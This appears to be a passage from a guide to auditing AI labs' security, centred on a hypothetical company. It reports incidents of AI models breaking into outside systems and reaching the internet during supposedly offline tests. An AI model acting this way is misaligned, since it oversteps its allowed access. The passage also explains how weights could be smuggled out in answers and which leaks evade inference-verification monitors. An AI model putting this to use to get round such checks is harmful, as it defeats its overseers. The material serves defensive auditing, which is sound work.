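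Larkfield's managers may doubt that the chance of theft is close to 30 percent. But this calculation includes only the company's lead over its rival. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, most of the harm from its theft would fall on people who have no say in how Larkfield protects it.

The slowdown also depends partly on design. Thiergart and colleagues let researchers experiment freely outside the enclaves, and RAND's restricted software lets people work with a model without being able to read its weights. A company can also prepare its buildings and chips now and adopt the slower working methods only when it has a model dangerous enough to need them. The preparation costs money but hardly slows today's research, so competition is a weak reason to skip it.

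## Testing whether weights could be copied out unnoticed

A thief who got past all of Larkfield's access controls and could read the weights of its best model would still have to send them out of the company. The weights are much larger than most things that leave Larkfield's servers, so an auditor can test one last barrier, the limit on how much data can leave the servers holding them, without knowing how the thief got in.

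### How long copying would take

Larkfield's best model has 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so its weights take up 1 terabyte (TB). Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could send them in about 13 minutes. If the thief has to hide them in normal traffic, the auditor can estimate the time as follows:

> days to copy = weight size after compression ÷ (daily outflow × share usable for hidden data)

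| Size to send | Daily outflow | Share usable for hidden data | Days to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 100% | 1 |
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 0.5% | 200 |
| 0.25 TB | 1 TB | 0.5% | 50 |

In the last row, the thief has compressed the weights to 4 bits per parameter. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows why a company must not base its limits on the uncompressed size.

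A slower theft gives the company more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues use a similar formula and assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 1 percent, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is 99 percent for a one-day copy, 61 percent for a 50-day copy and 13 percent for a 200-day copy. This assumption favors the company, because a thief who has gone unnoticed for three months has probably found a blind spot. But a slow theft also yields an older model, which may be worth much less by the time the copy is complete.

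Larkfield can lengthen the copying time by reducing the outflow or by making less of it usable for hidden data.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. With a limit of 1 TB a day, the full-size weights take a day to send and the compressed copy takes six hours, however fast the network is. The limit has to cover all the servers together. If 1,000 servers each had their own limit of 1 TB a day, a thief who controlled them all could send a thousandth of the weights from each and finish in under two minutes.

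Anthropic has used egress limits, which restrict the flow of data out of its systems, since at least May 2025. In its report on the safeguards it adopted that month, Anthropic called the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other new controls. It expected to lower them until even a thief who had broken into much of its other infrastructure would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. According to Anthropic's announcement, its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out where its data was going.

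In February 2026 Anthropic put egress limits first in a list of its notable security controls. It also stated that its defences did not aim to stop states with novel methods of attack, or insiders who can access systems that process weights. By August its computing clusters blocked all outbound traffic by default, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company gave no figure for its limits in any of these statements, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to copy the weights. An auditor who saw the figure could calculate this without publishing the figure.

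Auditors should test an egress limit as well as read its settings. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had reached real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Someone had left a connection open in a third party's test environment. No weights were involved, but a similar mistake could leave a way around an egress limit.

*Prevent Exfiltration*, guidance on one of the controls in the SL5 standard, calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that the limit holds even if the alarms fail. The limit protects weights only when they are much larger than the output the company needs to send. At 1 TB a day, a thief could send a 10-gigabyte model in under 15 minutes, so Larkfield has to protect its small models another way.

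The limit also has to leave room for customers. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service generates ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 1 TB would serve 33 million people for a day. A one-megabyte image uses about as much of the limit as a month of one person's text, so Larkfield could set a lower limit if it generated images on servers that don't hold its best model. It could also avoid sending out the model's hidden reasoning with each answer.

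### Checking answers for hidden data

Larkfield can't block all outgoing data on servers that answer customers. A thief who controls one of those servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers and have an accomplice posing as a customer collect them. For example, "big" could stand for 1 and "large" for 0. A filter that looks for strange text would probably miss this.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a defence called inference verification, which checks whether an answer really came from the declared model. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then uses random numbers to pick one. Those numbers come from a seed, a starting value that produces the same sequence every time. An honest server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore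 pick almost exactly the same tokens again, whereas hiding data means changing some of them. The check has four steps:

1. A gateway between the model and its customers logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks logged answers at random.
3. This server runs each answer through its own copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
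4. It measures how likely each difference is to have an innocent cause, and security staff investigate the large discrepancies.

Checking an answer takes much less computing than writing one, because the server can process all the tokens at once. Larkfield also doesn't need to check every answer. If a thief has tampered with 1 percent of the answers, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one that was tampered with.

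Rounding is the main innocent reason that a model gives different answers to the same prompt. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the result very slightly and can change which of two almost equally good tokens the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and found that the answers diverged at about 5 percent of positions. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machines, the answers diverged at 0.2 percent of positions.

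A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in differences that look like rounding. In the main experiments, rounding could change about 2 percent of tokens. If each of those tokens carries one bit through a choice between two options, the average is 0.02 bits per token. A thief who could choose freely from the model's whole vocabulary could send about 16 bits per token. The 0.02 figure is a simplification, because a thief might find prompts for which rounding could change many more tokens.

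### What the experiments found

Rinberg and colleagues tested two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, the larger of which has 30 billion. Each model answered 500 prompts from real conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. The researchers counted how many tokens the check would have accepted at each position, which sets an upper limit on how much data any method could hide.

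For the largest model tested, a thief who stayed within the accepted tokens could use less than 0.5 percent of the capacity for hidden data, so copying would take at least 200 times as long. A real thief would probably hide less data than this upper limit allows. However, the models tested are far smaller than those at the frontier, and the experiments left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers by having a small model draft text for a larger one.

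In the paper's main example, a 1 TB model with "1000Gb" of daily traffic takes about one day to copy without the check and more than 200 days with it. These figures are correct only if "Gb" means gigabytes. It normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 gigabytes, so copying would take eight days without the check and more than 1,600 with it.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1 percent), but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent (0.01 percent). The charts use percentages, which supports the lower figure. The rate applies to each token, so if errors are independent, a rate of 0.01 percent would wrongly flag about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers, while 1 percent would flag more than 99 percent.

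The results also depend on several assumptions, which an auditor would have to test:

- The checking server runs honest code, and its own connection is too restricted to leak the weights.
- The log contains every answer exactly as it left, and nobody can alter it afterwards.
- Every answer matches a customer's request.
- The thief can't predict which answers the server will check.
- The thief can't choose or influence the seeds.
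- Nobody can send information in other ways, such as by varying the delay before each reply.

The paper is inconsistent about whether outside attackers can choose seeds. They can in its main description of the threat, but an appendix assumes they can't, because a thief could use the choice of seed to send a message. Larkfield's auditor should use the stricter assumption and check that customers can't set the seed.

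The 200-day estimate applies only to a thief who wants to stay hidden. One who doesn't mind setting off the alarm could still send out all the weights in a day, unless Larkfield stops the traffic first. Larkfield could hold back each answer until it passes the check, but customers would wait longer.

### Alarms that run continuously

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and leave companies to decide when the scores should raise an alarm. This is difficult because a company that checks millions of answers will see some very odd tokens by chance. A follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026), proposed a way to combine the evidence. Warr works at Anthropic and also contributed to the earlier paper.

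Their monitor works like a series of bets that the server is leaking. The researchers first measure how often an honest answer contains a difference too large for rounding to explain easily. The monitor's score then starts at 1, rises after each answer that contains such a difference and falls after each one that doesn't.

Suppose 10 percent of honest answers contain one. At the largest bet the method allows, such an answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. The average multiplier on honest traffic is then:

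> 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

The score therefore doesn't tend to grow on honest traffic, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5 percent. The researchers set the alarm at that score. They allow another 0.5 percent for the chance that they mismeasured the honest rate, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. The full version averages seven scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as a large difference.

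Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models, using simulated streams of 250 answers. It caught every thief who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. They also tried a simpler rule, which raised an alarm at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous. This rule flagged nearly every harmless stream and missed every thief who did not know the seed. But they chose this rule themselves, so its failure doesn't show that the earlier method's scores are useless.

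A thief who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because they can tell which changes will look like rounding. On a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the monitor caught every such thief who leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's honest answers vary more. A longer stream of answers might have provided enough evidence to catch them.

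At 0.03 hidden bits per token and about four bytes of text per token, 1 TB of daily answers could carry a little under 1 GB of stolen data a day. Even a thief who tampered with every answer would need about nine months to copy out Larkfield's compressed weights, so the monitor would still be useful against the theft of a whole model.

The 1 percent limit on false alarms holds only while honest traffic resembles the traffic the researchers measured. Larkfield would have to measure its traffic again after changing the model or the software that runs it, or if customers began to send very different prompts. An auditor can check whether Larkfield has done so by comparing the date of the last measurement with the dates of software updates.

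### What to ask for

Larkfield's auditor should request:

- hourly measurements of outflow for every route out of the servers, from equipment that people with access to the weights can't alter
- a list of exceptions to the egress limit, each with an owner, a reason and an end date
- the results of all alarm tests, including failures
- the response time for each alarm, from the first unusual traffic to the moment it stopped

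The auditor can compare the outflow figures with the cloud providers' charges for outgoing data, then recalculate the copying time to include exceptions to the outflow limit. If a nightly backup job is allowed to send up to 20 TB a day, a thief who hijacks it can send out the full-size weights in 72 minutes, regardless of the limit on other traffic.

*Prevent Exfiltration* calls for regular tests in which someone tries to get data out. Larkfield's auditor can use a file of random data as large as the compressed weights, so that nothing valuable leaves. One attempt might run at full speed, another just below the limit and a third over several weeks. Only a couple of senior managers would know the dates. To test inference verification, the auditor can have an engineer alter some answers on a test server and see whether the check flags them. Since the method also detects software faults, six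 months without an alarm in the log may mean that the check isn't running.

Response times matter as much as the alarms. Suppose an alarm goes off 20 minutes into a theft and staff take another five hours to cut the connection. At 1 TB a day, 0.22 TB will have left. That is 89 percent of the compressed copy, though Larkfield might conclude that it lost less than a quarter of the weights. Larkfield could lower the limit, or have software cut the connection without waiting for a person.

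### Thefts these tests would miss

Someone who carries a disk out of the building sends nothing over the network, so the auditor has to rely on locks, searches and disk records. The tests also miss copies on machines outside the limit, such as a developer's workstation or a backup server, so they can cover only the locations in Larkfield's register of weights. A rival could also train its own model on a large number of Larkfield's answers without needing the weights. Inference verification would not detect this because every answer would be genuine.

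Small secrets are the hardest to protect in this way. A thief who has already copied an encrypted backup needs only the key, which may be 256 bits long. At 0.03 bits per token, the key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens each, and the monitor could easily miss a leak that short. Larkfield should keep its keys in hardware that can use them without revealing them, and the auditor should check that no copies exist elsewhere.

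## Reporting findings and following them up

By the end of July 2027, Larkfield's auditor has access logs, cloud bills, interview notes and the results of its own attempts to open the weights. A bank deciding whether to host Larkfield's next model needs a conclusion it can use and enough detail to judge how much to trust it.

### The parts of a report

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Larkfield's auditor could set out its report like this:

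1. The scope lists the systems, sites and dates the auditor examined, and what it left out.
2. The criteria appear word for word, with the date of each company promise.
3. The level of assurance comes with the assumptions behind it.
4. A list of refused evidence gives each request Larkfield turned down, its reason, and what the auditor would have tested.
5. The findings start with the most serious.
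6. Larkfield responds in its own words.
7. The overall conclusion states when it lapses.

Two METR publications offer examples of some of these parts. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March, so its findings should not be read as covering April. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage report lists public and non-public evidence separately, which shows readers what they can check for themselves.

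The list of refusals will matter at OpenAI. Apollo Research, one of the company's four outside assessors, has announced that OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would expose intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) If Apollo published the number of refusals for each reason, readers could see whether OpenAI had refused two requests on security grounds or twenty.

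### Two findings in full

The auditor grades each finding by how much harm the fault could do, how easily someone could exploit it and whether anyone could undo the damage. Larkfield's worst finding concerns its weights:

> **Finding 1 (critical): three accounts could open the weights without a second approval.** The audit tested whether, from 1 January to 30 June 2027, a second authorised person had to give approval before anyone could read or copy the unencrypted weights of Larkfield's best model. A single unapproved access counts as a failure. Three of the 412 logged accesses had no approval, all from one old administrator account. Two other accounts had the same power, and on 14 July an engineer used one of them, alone, to open the weights while the auditor watched. Larkfield had kept the three old accounts for emergencies when it moved its weights to a new store in 2026, and no one was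 responsible for reviewing them. As a result, any of three engineers could have copied the weights without a colleague's knowledge. The one who did open them says she was repairing a backup. Network records show no transfer large enough to contain the weights, but they would not show a copy made to a disk. Larkfield should close the accounts within 24 hours. Within 30 days, it should make the storage software refuse every read that lacks a second approval, and trace what happened to the files the engineer opened.

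The finding on compute is less urgent:

> **Finding 2 (major): 40 large training jobs ran without approval.** Larkfield's framework requires a recorded approval before any training job of more than 100,000 chip-hours starts. In the year to 30 June 2027, the scheduler ran 340 such jobs, but the approval register contains only 300. The other 40 used 12 million chip-hours. The scheduler does not require an approval number if an engineer labels the job "hardware testing", and several engineers said they used the label to save time. At 60 percent utilisation, 12 million chip-hours are enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a quarter of California's threshold for a new frontier model, but it could give an existing model a dangerous skill that the safety committee would not know to test for. Larkfield should change the scheduler within 14 days to require an approval number whatever the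 label. It should also review all 40 jobs within 60 days and test any model they changed.

About 12 percent of the large jobs lacked approval, compared with 0.7 percent of the accesses to the weights. The finding about the weights should still take priority, because Larkfield can't recover a stolen copy, whereas it can still test a model it missed. The auditor should tell Larkfield about the three accounts on the day it discovers them.

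Larkfield may correct errors of fact. If it proves that two of the 40 jobs did test hardware, the auditor lowers the number to 38. Larkfield may also argue that the engineer was allowed to see the weights anyway, and the auditor should print that argument beside its own answer that the rule required a second person.

A company may also rewrite the document under review. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended the original because that version assessed the report as METR had first received it. If a reviewer published only the updated review, a company could submit a weak document, fix it with the reviewer's help and appear to have needed no correction.

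### How a refusal changes the conclusion

Accountants have standard names for the conclusions an auditor can reach. Applied to Larkfield's two-person rule, they would work like this:

| Access | Evidence | Conclusion | Accountants' name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | No unapproved access was possible | Larkfield kept the rule for all six months | Unqualified |
| Complete | Three accounts bypassed the rule | Larkfield did not keep the rule | Adverse |
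| Larkfield refused a visit to the bank | No fault in any other copy | Larkfield kept the rule, except that the auditor could not examine the bank's copy | Qualified |
| Larkfield refused the storage logs and a live test | Policies and interviews only | The auditor cannot say whether Larkfield kept the rule | Disclaimer |

A conclusion of "cannot say" sounds milder than "did not keep", so a company that knows about a fault could gain by refusing access. The auditor can reduce that advantage by reporting the refusal in the first paragraph and, if Larkfield had no adequate reason for it, counting it against the company. Once the auditor has proof of a failure, such as the engineer opening the weights alone on 14 July, the conclusion would be adverse even if Larkfield withheld every log.

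### Who should see what

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, company executives and, in some cases, regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. For Finding 1, Larkfield's board committee needs the names of the accounts, the engineer's explanation and the date on which managers first knew. If a senior manager had told the engineer to skip the approval, the committee should see the finding before he does.

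A regulator needs enough evidence to decide whether Larkfield broke its framework, but the Illinois law entitles officials only to a redacted copy. The auditor could offer to show them the rest on Larkfield's premises. The bank should also learn that one of its administrators, acting alone, can open the weights, since only the bank can fix that.

In the public version, the auditor could report that three accounts bypassed the two-person rule, that one of them opened the weights three times, and that Larkfield has closed all three. A thief would learn little from this. The auditor should leave out the names of the accounts and the storage system, and delay publication for a few days if the accounts are still open.

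### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. The report supports this rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious damage unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

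METR published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

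Larkfield's auditor should separate its judgments in the same way. A company can be safe for now even though its safety argument is poor, and a reader who sees only "METR agrees that risk is low" would miss this. How long the conclusion holds also depends on the reason for it. If risk is low because models can't yet do much harm unnoticed, a more capable model could make the conclusion obsolete at once.

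METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of its public report, and they led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check those examples, and anyone who read only the public report would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

The review was also much narrower than an audit. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its controls but did not test the controls themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes to wording and method after feedback but did not change its conclusions. That speaks well of Anthropic in this case, but if a company did block a review, the public might never hear of it.

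### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have shifted its position in talks with some evaluators.

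The companies fear that evaluators who work inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators familiar to it had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want the power to approve full texts. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

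Another Reuters source, who knew of past dealings with the companies, said that information about a model's risks can overlap with what a company considers secret, which can lead to arguments and redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

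METR and Redwood Research stood by the findings in their report on the Hugging Face breach, but said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted it. A company can therefore influence a report without removing anything from it.

The companies' case for redaction is stronger when publication could cause harm. In November METR released a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive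 and might also show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR had at least secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers know that Anthropic redacted important evidence, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed.

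*Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in the Financial Express, suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold. The published report would still give the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. Such a reviewer might well have accepted McCandlish's second reason, but the decision would not have been made by a company two weeks from going public. Larkfield's contract could name the reviewer before the audit starts, when neither side knows which findings it will want to hide.

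### When a conclusion lapses

Brundage and colleagues want findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Larkfield's report could say that readers should stop relying on its conclusion about weights after 31 December 2027, or earlier if any of these things happens:

- Larkfield stores the weights somewhere the auditor did not examine.
- It changes the software that controls access to them.
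- An intruder reaches a system that holds them.
- Someone new gains control of the company.

The auditor can keep a public page that marks the conclusion as current, under review or withdrawn. Larkfield would have to report these events within a few days.

A new model does not require the auditor to repeat the whole audit. If Larkfield keeps the new weights in the same store under the same rules, a short check of custody may be enough. Any conclusion that relied on the old model's limited abilities needs new tests. Revised documents can also require another review. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report in March and promised to update its review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinion.

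When new evidence shows that a conclusion was wrong from the start, an auditor should say so, because people who relied on it need to know. For example, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company later downgraded its own verdict from February 2026.

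After an incident, the auditor should look beyond the company's first search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases of Claude models breaking into outside systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, the company noticed a set that the scan had missed, and found a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. An auditor could test such a search by planting a few realistic fake incidents and checking whether it finds them.

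### Proof that a fault is fixed

A company's announcement that it has fixed a problem doesn't show that the fix works. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published changes it had made after the break-ins, while it was still planning an independent review. Acting quickly was sensible, but an auditor would keep the finding open until it had tested the changes.

For Finding 1, Larkfield's auditor asks an engineer to try all three old accounts again, then searches for other accounts with the same power. A clean log would take much longer to provide convincing evidence. If nothing had changed and each access still had a 3 in 412 chance of lacking approval, the number of approved accesses in a row needed to bring the chance of a lucky streak down to 5 percent would be:

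> *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − 3/412) ≈ 410

At Larkfield's usual rate, that would take another six months. The same calculation for the unapproved training jobs gives 24 jobs, which would take less than four weeks. The auditor can speed this up too by submitting a harmless large job labelled "hardware testing" and checking that the scheduler rejects it.

The repair also has to remove the cause. If Larkfield closes the three accounts but still has nobody responsible for emergency accounts, the same problem may recur by next summer.

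### If the company ignores a finding

Larkfield may decide not to fix a fault. That can be reasonable if the fault is minor and a named manager gives a reason and sets a date to reconsider. Leaving Finding 1 unfixed is much harder to defend, because outsiders would bear much of the harm from a theft.

When the deadline for fixing a finding passes, the auditor should first ask the manager responsible, then go to the board committee. In case the committee does nothing either, the contract should let the auditor report overdue critical findings to regulators without Larkfield's consent, because the White House accord carries no penalty and California can act on a breach of the framework only if it learns of it.

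The auditor can also publish a list of overdue findings, withdraw its conclusion, or resign and explain why. Customers and insurers may then respond even if the law imposes no penalty. These steps work only if Larkfield agreed to them in the contract. A company that expects to ignore findings will resist them, so the people appointing the auditor should ask for them before the audit begins.
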